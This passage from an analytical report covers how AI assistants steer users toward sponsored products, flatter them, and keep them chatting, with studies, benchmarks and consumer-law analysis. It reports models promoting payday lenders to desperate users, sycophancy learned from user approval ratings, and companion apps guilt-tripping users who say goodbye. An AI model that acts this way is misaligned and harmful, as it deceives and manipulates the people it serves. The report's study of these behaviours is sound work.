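Wu and colleagues also tested a product that could do serious harm. Customers told the assistant that they were short of rent, could not afford a brother's insulin or had gambled away their savings. The system prompt named two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, and asked the model to promote them when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". A model could easily have followed that instruction without mentioning the lenders. Of the ten models in this test, only Claude Opus 4.5 left the lenders out almost every time, and the others suggested them in more than 60% of trials.

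Maier and colleagues report even higher rates of promotion, in 958 of 1,000 trials with open-weight models and all 200 with the OpenAI models. However, their software only searched each answer for the lenders' names or phrases such as "payday loan", so an answer that advised the customer to avoid payday loans would count as promoting them.

The team read 30 random answers and estimated that such mistakes inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty answers are too few to establish that, because even if none contained a mistake, the true share could be as high as about 10%. The models clearly mentioned these loans very often, but "200 out of 200" counts mentions, and someone would have to read the answers properly to tell how many recommended the loans.

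### Asking for a neutral table

Operators can try to prevent an assistant from steering customers toward sponsored options by changing the system prompt, but the results are mixed. An instruction to act only in the customer's interest reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. In the original study, the same instruction made GPT-5.1 recommend the sponsored flight more often, and the researchers do not explain why.

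Users may be able to do better themselves. Maier and colleagues tried adding four short requests to the customer's message:

| What the customer added | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
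| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of answers that recommended the sponsored flight. The request for a table worked best, and all three judges agreed that it had a large effect.

The paper's title overstates the table's role, though. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked almost as well without a table. Nobody tested a table alone. A table does let the customer see the prices and check the recommendation, which is useful when more than price matters. Someone with a bad back may not want the cheapest mattress, but could ask for a table of price, firmness and return policy.

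This advice is easy to follow and worth following, but it has been tested only on a choice between two flights and mostly on small or old models. It also helps only people who suspect they need it. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that someone desperate for rent money is unlikely to shop around. The model can also compare only the flights it has been given, so if an operator removes the cheaper flight from the list, the table will show the sponsor's flight without it and still look neutral.

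## Designs that keep users talking, agreeing and paying

The chatbots that pushed sponsored books and flights had instructions to do so. An assistant can also learn to flatter people or keep them talking without being told to, if its provider trains it on what users approve of and then releases the version they return to most.

### How approval turns into flattery

In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model answers a prompt, a scoring system rates the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several scores, including ones for whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users.

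Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she plans to quit her job and sell mattresses online. One answer calls the plan brave, and another points out that she has no savings. If she and thousands of other users press thumbs-up on the praise, training on those ratings will teach the model to praise plans. Users rate an answer by how it feels to read, before they can know how the business will do.

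A/B tests can also lead a provider to choose the version of a model that keeps users talking. If the test measures return visits, the version that brings more people back scores higher, whether they return for good advice or for flattery.

These tests probably influence models less than the ratings used in training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that testing one proposed update yields a single bit of information, whether to keep it or drop it, and says such tests had probably not shaped models much by then. Ratings can change a model far more because they affect it answer by answer.

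### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained almost at once that it praised everything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

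In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account days later, it said the update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment, and outsiders cannot verify it without access to the training.

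Before OpenAI released the new version, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. However, the automated evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went with the users' reaction, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users in the test preferred the winning version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that version was too eager to keep the conversation going. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. A spokesperson said OpenAI watches it because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

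Return visits are reasonable to measure because people do come back to useful tools. But counting them cannot distinguish usefulness from flattery, and here the count favoured a version that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with advice that soon turns out badly, but users can stay satisfied for months with an assistant that never contradicts them.

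The withdrawal also only partly fixed the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI may not have intended the flattery at first, but from then on it knowingly kept some of it in the product.

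The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of the people were hospitalised and three died. These cases show how serious the harm could be, but not how often flattery caused it, since some of them might have become ill anyway.

In August 2025, OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year-end. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, and some protested. A provider that reduces flattery may therefore lose some customers.

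Newer models still flatter people. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. This may be partly because there are few facts on these subjects that an assistant could use to contradict the user. In a conversation about a marriage, the assistant also has only the user's account.

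### What DarkBench counted

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2025) was an early attempt to measure dark patterns in models' answers. It tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral with 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour. Three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judged the 9,240 answers, and human experts reviewed samples.

| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
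|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to become the user's friend, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material, such as misinformation or advice on crime | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Claiming or implying that it is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Making the provider's own products look better | 29% |
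| Sycophancy | Even slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's views | 13% |

The average across all six was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Because the prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, these figures do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

Two of the categories, harmful generation and sneaking, are hard to accept as dark patterns. Writing a fake news story on request is a safety failure, but it harms other people and gives the user what he asked for. A summary that changes a text's meaning does let the user down, but it may just be a bad summary, and the provider gains nothing obvious from it. Without these two categories, the average falls to about 39%.

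The judges assessed "user retention" by looking for offers of friendship, so the name is misleading: nobody measured whether users stayed longer. Brand bias fits the idea of a dark pattern best, since the provider gains and the user may not notice. The brand bias rate was 64% for GPT-4 and 1% for Mistral 7B. In this category, the Gemini judge was more lenient towards Gemini models than the other two judges were. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models "are explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, which goes beyond their evidence. A model trained on far more text about ChatGPT than about its rivals might favour ChatGPT without anyone having planned this.

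*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, AAAI 2026) extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and nearly 40 models, the newest from mid-2025. It used ten categories, two of which applied only to models that show their reasoning. User retention was again very common, at 72% on the Chinese prompts and 75% on the English ones. The English scores ranged from 36% for GPT-4o to 96% for one version of Qwen3, with Claude Opus 4 at about 41% and GPT-4.1 at 80%.

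The overall average was only 28% in Chinese and 29% in English, compared with 48% in the earlier test. The drop probably reflects changes in the prompts, categories and judging rather than better models, because Llama 3 70B, a downloadable model included in both tests, went from 61% to 30%, and its rate of anthropomorphisation fell from 60% to zero. Such rates can help compare models within one test, but they are a poor guide to the absolute size of the problem.

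Even the figures within one test need checking. Liu and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4 as the best model, with an English average of 11.7%, but its scores in the eight general categories average about 17%, which would still put it first. Neither benchmark covers models released in 2026, and both tested models without the memory and private system prompts that shape the actual products.

### When the user says goodbye

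People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which gives a companion app a chance to stop them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest chats.

They then tested how six popular apps respond. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, then said something like "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, such as making the user feel guilty or acting as though the user could not leave.

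| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average without Flourish, a wellness app, is 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives 43%, which does not match these counts.

De Freitas and colleagues infer that the behaviour is part of the apps' default design, because it appeared after only four exchanges. That is plausible for Replika, which offers a single companion. It is less certain for Character.AI, where users create the characters and a character may be jealous because its creator wrote it that way. The company still chooses which characters to show, though, and the researchers picked from popular ones. Flourish shows that a companion can simply say goodbye, but it is a public benefit corporation and earns less from keeping people in the app.

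To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an invented app and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would want to stop using it.

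| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Extra time | Wish to leave the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
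| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking significantly longer. The increase of up to 14 times cited in the abstract looks large because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing more. The most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of people repeated that they were going. Some were annoyed, and 43% were polite, including one who told the needy Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Questionnaire responses suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment or guilt. Guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

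The reply that promised "one more thing" kept people longest and did not make readers significantly keener to leave the app. Replies in which the companion begged or grabbed the user made them much keener to leave. Customers may therefore punish a company for a clingy companion but not for one that plays on their curiosity, and a company that tested all five replies for chat length and complaints would choose the "one more thing" reply. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting if they suspect manipulation. Knowing about the tactic may therefore offer some protection.

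The experiments have limits. Jessie's users were paid participants who said goodbye because the software prompted them to, so they may have had no other reason to leave. The people who rated the invented app had never used it, and nobody tracked real customers to see whether they cancelled.

### What people gain from companions

AI companions also help some people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which talking to one eased loneliness because people felt heard. Kran and colleagues cite other work in which chatbots gave emotional comfort and reduced suicidal thoughts.

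OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be partly because lonely people talk to it more, so the result does not prove that long conversations harmed anyone.

None of these benefits seems to depend on making conversations hard to leave. A person who feels heard for half an hour has already benefited by the time she says goodbye, and she can return for comfort the next day. The benefits of companions therefore don't justify replies that pressure users to stay, although some users may enjoy a dramatic farewell as part of a story they chose.

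### Questions that invite another turn

General assistants rarely beg users to keep talking, but they often end an answer with an offer to do more. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues call this the "validate-inform-extend loop", in which the assistant praises the question, answers it and suggests a next step. They saw it frequently in Claude and ChatGPT, including in the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. In one example, a chatbot kept offering more ways to cook potatoes.

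An assistant sometimes needs to ask questions to do its task, such as what a room's dimensions are. But it has no good reason to say that one common mistake makes back pain worse and then ask whether the user wants to know what it is, because if the mistake matters, the answer should include it. Joshi and colleagues show ChatGPT using a similar line, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". This resembles the companion's "one more thing", though the tone is more businesslike, and it probably also works by making users curious.

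Neither team measured how much these questions lengthen conversations, and users can easily ignore them. Longer chats don't always benefit a provider, which pays for the computing behind every reply, but they are worth more if it shows ads or sells extra messages.

### The reminder to take a break

ChatGPT's break reminder was meant to help people stop. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the idea came from the safety researchers who worked on the March 2025 study with MIT. The researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team for it, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI took up the idea months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. It added the reminder shortly before releasing GPT-5 that August, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

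The reminder's design worked against its purpose. The only alternative to the prominent "keep chatting" button was labelled "This was helpful", so users had to guess that praising the reminder was the way to stop. Someone who has been talking for hours, and may be tired or upset, is likely to press "keep chatting".

This break reminder is a mild dark pattern, because anyone can close the window and a reminder with bad buttons may still be better than none. But OpenAI could easily have fixed it by using two equally sized buttons labelled "Take a break" and "Keep chatting". Joshi and colleagues judged the design from an image OpenAI published and did not test how users responded.

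### Upgrade offers at emotional moments

Companion apps can also ask for money when the user is least likely to refuse. When a user without a paid account tried to open Replika's blurred selfies, the companion wrote, "No worries! Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". The word "together" presents the subscription as a step in the relationship, so declining it can feel like a small rejection of the companion.

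Arguments can have the same effect. Hiniker and colleagues interviewed people who considered themselves in a romantic relationship with an AI, and some said the AI had accused them of not really loving it. One said that arguments used up the free messages quickly, "and then you have to pay". People in the middle of an argument want to defend themselves or make up, so they reach the paywall when they least want to stop.

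These are users' own accounts and do not establish that any company programmed its companions to start fights near the limit. But a company that keeps whichever version sells the most subscriptions could end up with quarrelsome companions without planning it.

A limit on free messages is a normal business practice if users can see it coming. ChatGPT shows people how many messages they have left with its better model, which lets them plan, although Joshi and colleagues find the accompanying request to upgrade pushy. A companion app could show a similar counter from the start of each chat and keep the sales message out of the companion's replies. Users would then know that the company was asking for money, and could refuse without feeling that they had hurt someone.

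## The law on steering users' choices

A chatbot can persuade someone to buy a more expensive flight, or to keep talking for another ten minutes, without saying anything false. Consumer law covers only some of this steering, because lawmakers wrote it mainly to deal with lies, hidden payments and high-pressure selling. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed closing part of this gap. American states have passed narrower laws about companion apps.

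### Disguised advertising in the United States

Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to sales claims as well as privacy promises. In both cases, the FTC must show that a company is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. If a company targets a particular group, such as people in pain, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. It judges the overall impression, so an answer can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. Exaggerated praise, such as calling a mattress "heavenly", is allowed because reasonable people don't take it as a statement of fact.

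An advertisement that people don't recognise as one can be deceptive even if everything in it is true, because people trust independent advice more than a sales pitch. The FTC therefore expects companies to make ads recognisable and anyone who recommends a product to disclose a commission. In 2013 its staff told search engines to keep paid results distinguishable whatever form search took in future, and to disclose them aloud if a voice read out the results. In 2023 staff wrote that people should know when an AI product steers them because of a commercial relationship.

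Such guidance does not bind courts, but the FTC has acted on the same principle. In 2020 the loan comparison website LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle charges that it sold places in rankings it called objective. A back-pain site would be doing much the same thing if its chatbot ranked mattresses by commission.

In the flight-booking experiment, many models did not mention the sponsorship. A real site that presented such answers as independent advice, with no label elsewhere on the page, would probably be breaking the law. A mattress shop probably would not be breaking it by leaving its own bot's answers unlabelled, because customers know the bot belongs to the shop.

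### Companion apps and the states

The 2022 FTC staff report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* describes four kinds of design, which create false beliefs, hide important information, lead to unauthorised charges, or undermine privacy choices. An AI companion that begs a user to stay fits none of them well, since the user can see the purpose of the plea and pays nothing extra. The FTC could call the plea unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury, and losing ten minutes would be unlikely to qualify.

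In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, without accusing any company of breaking the law. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes a complaint that three organisations filed with the FTC in January 2025, alleging that Replika's maker used faked testimonials and upgrade offers that exploited vulnerable users. The FTC does not have to act on such complaints.

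California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, specifically regulates companion chatbots. Companies must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York requires regular reminders for adults too, but only its attorney general can enforce the law.

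SB 243 defines a companion partly by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so it may cover a general assistant with memory. It excludes bots used only for customer service. An early draft would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the product more, but legislators removed this requirement. The final law therefore does little to protect adults from a companion that tries to keep them talking whenever they say goodbye. Another California bill, SB 300, would address manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. Mills reports that it cleared an Assembly committee in August 2026.

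Families and state officials have put more pressure on companion apps than the FTC has. According to Mills, families settled five wrongful-death suits over chatbots in January 2026, and in March the Texas attorney general began investigating Character.AI over allegedly deceptive mental health services for children. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. Other companies may still license its technology, so the product could outlast the company that families sued.

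Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT. The case was still undecided in September 2026, when *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) argued that the suit could give other plaintiffs a model to follow and show legislators what to prohibit, even if Florida loses.

### The cheaper plan that Microsoft's customers did not see

A company can also steer users' choices before they talk to its assistant. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft over how it added its assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365, the subscription for programs such as Word and Excel. The price of an annual Personal plan had risen from A$109 to A$159. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, although they could also have moved to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old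 price. Customers allegedly saw that plan only after they had started to cancel.

If the allegation is right, Microsoft gave customers accurate information about two options but didn't tell them about the third. Most people who need Word would not try cancelling to see what happens. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to customers who switched to Classic.

There appears to be no judgment in the ACCC's case yet. In November, Carolino (2026) reported in *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* that the court had rejected one man's claims about three emails in a separate case. Britain's competition regulator opened its own investigation into whether Microsoft obscured the Classic plan, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*.

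### Europe's general rules on selling

The European Union's main law on steering users' choices is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It applies to any company that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based, and prohibits misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling. A broader clause prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour.

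The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including showing search results without clearly disclosing that a company paid for an advertisement or a higher position. Legislators had search engines and marketplaces in mind, but they defined ranking as the prominence given to a product, whatever technology presents it. The rule could therefore plausibly cover an assistant that names a paying company's mattress first.

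Aggressive selling includes using a position of power to pressure people in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Authorities can consider whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgment. A merely enthusiastic sales pitch would not meet this test, but a bot might if it saved its offer for the moment when a customer was most frightened about her back.

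Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it available to the public. A private conversation with ChatGPT falls outside that definition. Meta AI's feed of shared chats was public, and Character.AI's catalogue of characters probably counts as public too, so Article 25 may cover those parts of the products. Classifying an assistant's web search as a search engine would bring other duties, but not this one.

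Even on a platform, Article 25 does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes. This excludes most sales tactics and most tricks for obtaining consent, so Article 25 adds little protection for users of assistants.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is not limited to platforms. It has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority has to establish a manipulative technique, a distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

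The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. "Subliminal" means beyond the user's awareness, so text that she reads is rarely subliminal. The Commission accepted in its 2025 guidelines that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training, so "purposefully" need not mean that somebody planned the manipulation. Chatbots' flat descriptions of unsponsored books might qualify as manipulative or deceptive because they looked neutral.

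The technique must then have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An experiment with a control group, like the one on e-books, can show that a chatbot changed people's choices. But good advice also changes choices, so an authority would also need evidence that the chatbot made people less able to judge the products.

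Ordinary sponsored steering is most likely to escape the ban because the harm is too small. The ban applies only if the user's decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Commission counts financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, and small harms can add up. Even so, a customer who pays $90 too much for a decent mattress has probably not suffered significant harm. An extra $700 for a flight is more serious for someone with $1,000, and a payday loan pushed on someone who has just gambled away his savings is more serious still.

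The Act's preamble also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. A provider could therefore steer thousands of people to slightly worse products and argue that it had only advertised to them. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm.

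The Act's disclosure duties do not fill this gap. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule does not require them to reveal who pays for a recommendation or what the system prompt contains. In the British political experiment, a label that only identified the AI did not reduce its influence.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

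On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. According to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), legislators designed the directive for a market without personalisation or subscription-based digital services. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. The new rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force, probably not before 2028.

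| Proposed article | What it would do | Where it might affect assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers | Cute AI's "still leave cruelly" button |
| 12 | Ban ads targeted by profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health | A mattress ad chosen from a stored note about back pain |
| 17 | Require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use | Replika's rewards for daily logins |
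| 26 | Make agents disclose payments and ask before a purchase | A shopping agent that earns commission |

Article 10 closely resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would cover every trader with an online interface. Ten practices would be unlawful in all circumstances. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists them from a leaked draft, so the details may have changed. The ten include making cancellation harder than signing up, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and wrongly suggesting that there are no alternatives. The last closely matches the ACCC's allegation against Microsoft.

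Companion apps would be harder to judge. A user who leaves a chat is not obviously refusing an offer, so Cute AI's button might fall outside the list. The general ban could still cover it, because the draft treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as a clarification of existing law. A user's decision to stay another ten minutes would then count as commercial even though the user has paid nothing.

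The list also bans notifications that falsely suggest somebody has contacted the user. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents in which Meta described training chatbots to message people first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Courts would have to decide whether a chatbot counts as somebody under this ban.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises Article 17 in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Article 17 covers autoplay, streaks and some AI interactions, but companies could leave them on until the user objects. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models. Yet 58% of the people who supported EU action in its consultation wanted to opt in. Their view is more convincing, because people who use a product compulsively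 may be the least likely to look for a way to turn these features off.

Critics also disagree about who counts as vulnerable. Sibony and colleagues approve of the draft for recognising that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that loneliness, exhaustion or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect these states. Under the draft, a circumstance must be grave enough to impair judgment, so a tired person with an aching back might not qualify.

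The important provision for shopping agents is Article 26. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some or none. Whatever they chose, the agent would have to ask for confirmation and disclose the conflict of interest if its provider was paid for proposing a contract or had another such conflict. In Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), lawyers at William Fry describe this as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. An agent funded by subscriptions could complete a purchase without interrupting the consumer, while one funded by commissions would have to stop each time, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid conflicts.

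Calling this "loyalty" is generous, though, because the agent could still propose the worse mattress as long as it disclosed the payment. Article 26 also covers only software that can conclude contracts, so a chatbot that just gives advice would fall under the general rules. Financial services, including payday loans, are exempt.

The Commission could enforce some of the new rules itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. That should help with American and Chinese providers, which a single national authority may struggle to investigate.

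A second proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, concerns minors. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, providers of general chatbots as well as companions would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. The short exchanges that researchers use to study goodbyes would not be enough to detect it.

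### A labelled recommendation, worded to persuade

Suppose a visitor to a website about back pain asks its assistant to recommend a mattress. The assistant recommends one for $1,400, marked "Sponsored", and warmly explains how it suits the pain she has described. It mentions a $700 alternative in one flat sentence, with a warning that some buyers found it too firm. Everything the assistant writes is true, and she can see both prices.

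The FTC would find this harder to challenge than an unlabelled recommendation. It could argue that the answer still gives the false impression of a fair comparison, particularly if the site advertises "independent advice". It would have more trouble calling the practice unfair, because she could have avoided the extra cost by choosing the cheaper mattress. SB 243 does not deal with recommendations.

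In the EU today, the label probably satisfies the rule on paid rankings. An authority would have to show that the assistant left out something important about the cheaper mattress, or that the lopsided wording fell short of professional diligence. Article 25 would not apply because a site that only gives private advice is not a platform. The AI Act would probably not apply either, since spending $700 on a good mattress is unlikely to count as significant harm for most people.

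An authority would have its best argument under the proposed Article 10, which would ban manipulation as well as deception. Investigators could compare how the assistant describes sponsored and unsponsored mattresses across many conversations. A court would still have to decide what separates manipulation from salesmanship. If the assistant could also place the order, Article 26 would require a disclosure and a confirmation, but the label might count as the disclosure and the user's click as the confirmation.

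So the recommendation is probably lawful now on both sides of the Atlantic. That depends heavily on the assumption that a label makes people wary, but in the e-book experiment more than half of the people who were warned still chose a sponsored book.

### Should an assistant owe its user loyalty?

These laws mostly treat the company behind an assistant as a seller, and customers expect a seller to promote what it sells. A lawyer or trustee has a stricter duty to put the client's interests first in the matter the client relies on them for. The legal scholars Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed versions of this duty for companies that hold people's data. Such a duty of loyalty would forbid the back-pain site from favouring the $1,400 mattress in return for money, even with a label.

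The case for it is strongest where disclosure works badly, such as when users cannot tell that the wording favours one product. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that AI companies have kept only about half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

That group wants Congress to impose a different duty, a duty of care. Companies would have to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test their chatbots and publish the results. A provider could meet that duty and still steer adults toward whichever product it was paid most to recommend. In Europe, DSA Observatory (2026) proposed extending the existing duty of professional diligence so that exploiting a digital advantage over consumers would breach it. This would cover adults without creating an entirely new duty.

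In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the serious objection that, in a business that depends on advertising, a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with the duties directors already owe to the company and its shareholders. Courts might resolve the conflict by interpreting loyalty so weakly that it changed nothing, or so strictly that free, ad-funded services could not survive. Loyalty is also hard to define for a companion app, because depending on the app may be unhealthy for some users and the main source of comfort for others.

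In the United States, new duties would also have to survive First Amendment challenges. Courts do not protect misleading commercial speech, and they allow governments to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures more readily than to restrict what companies can say. A law requiring providers to disclose payments would therefore be fairly likely to survive, but one limiting how warmly an assistant could praise a product would not. Courts have also not resolved whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, and the parties later settled.

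In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues against hurried regulation. By August 2026 state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots. If many pass, a provider may face different rules on reminders and age checks, and different definitions of a companion, in each state. A large company can afford to comply more easily than a small one. Ambrose also opposes bans on targeted advertising and thinks legislators are scapegoating sycophancy.

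This is a good argument for one national law, but not against having duties at all. The Commission gives the same reason for replacing 27 sets of national rules with a single regulation. Even Ambrose, who criticizes broader regulation, supports mandatory disclosure of paid content, the most basic duty.

Legislators could avoid some of the difficulties with a narrower duty of loyalty. When someone asks an assistant for advice, companies would not be allowed to let payment change which products it recommends or how it describes them, but they could still sell clearly separate ads. American courts might object to the limit on descriptions, and the duty would not help someone whose AI companion keeps her talking for free.

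## How trust is lost, and how that can be measured

There would be less need for legal rules if users quickly abandoned any assistant that favoured a sponsor. Whether they would depends on three things that people often lump together as "trust". Trust itself is the user's belief that the assistant will be honest with her. Reliance is behaviour, such as buying the mattress it recommends or telling it about her back trouble. An assistant is trustworthy if its advice still serves her when the company behind it could earn more by favouring someone else.

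A person can distrust a company and still use its assistant every day because her job requires it. Another can trust an assistant that has steered her for months. What matters for the user's welfare is whether she relies on an assistant that deserves it:

| | She relies on it | She stops relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest assistant** | She gets good advice | She loses good advice |
| **Steered assistant** | The company exploits her | She avoids the harm |

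A loss of trust is harmful when it drives people away from good assistants. A scandal at one company might do this if users can't tell which other companies behave the same way. If a company exploits people without their noticing, the harm continues because their trust does not fall, and a provider that tracks only trust ratings would not detect it.

### What people say and what they do

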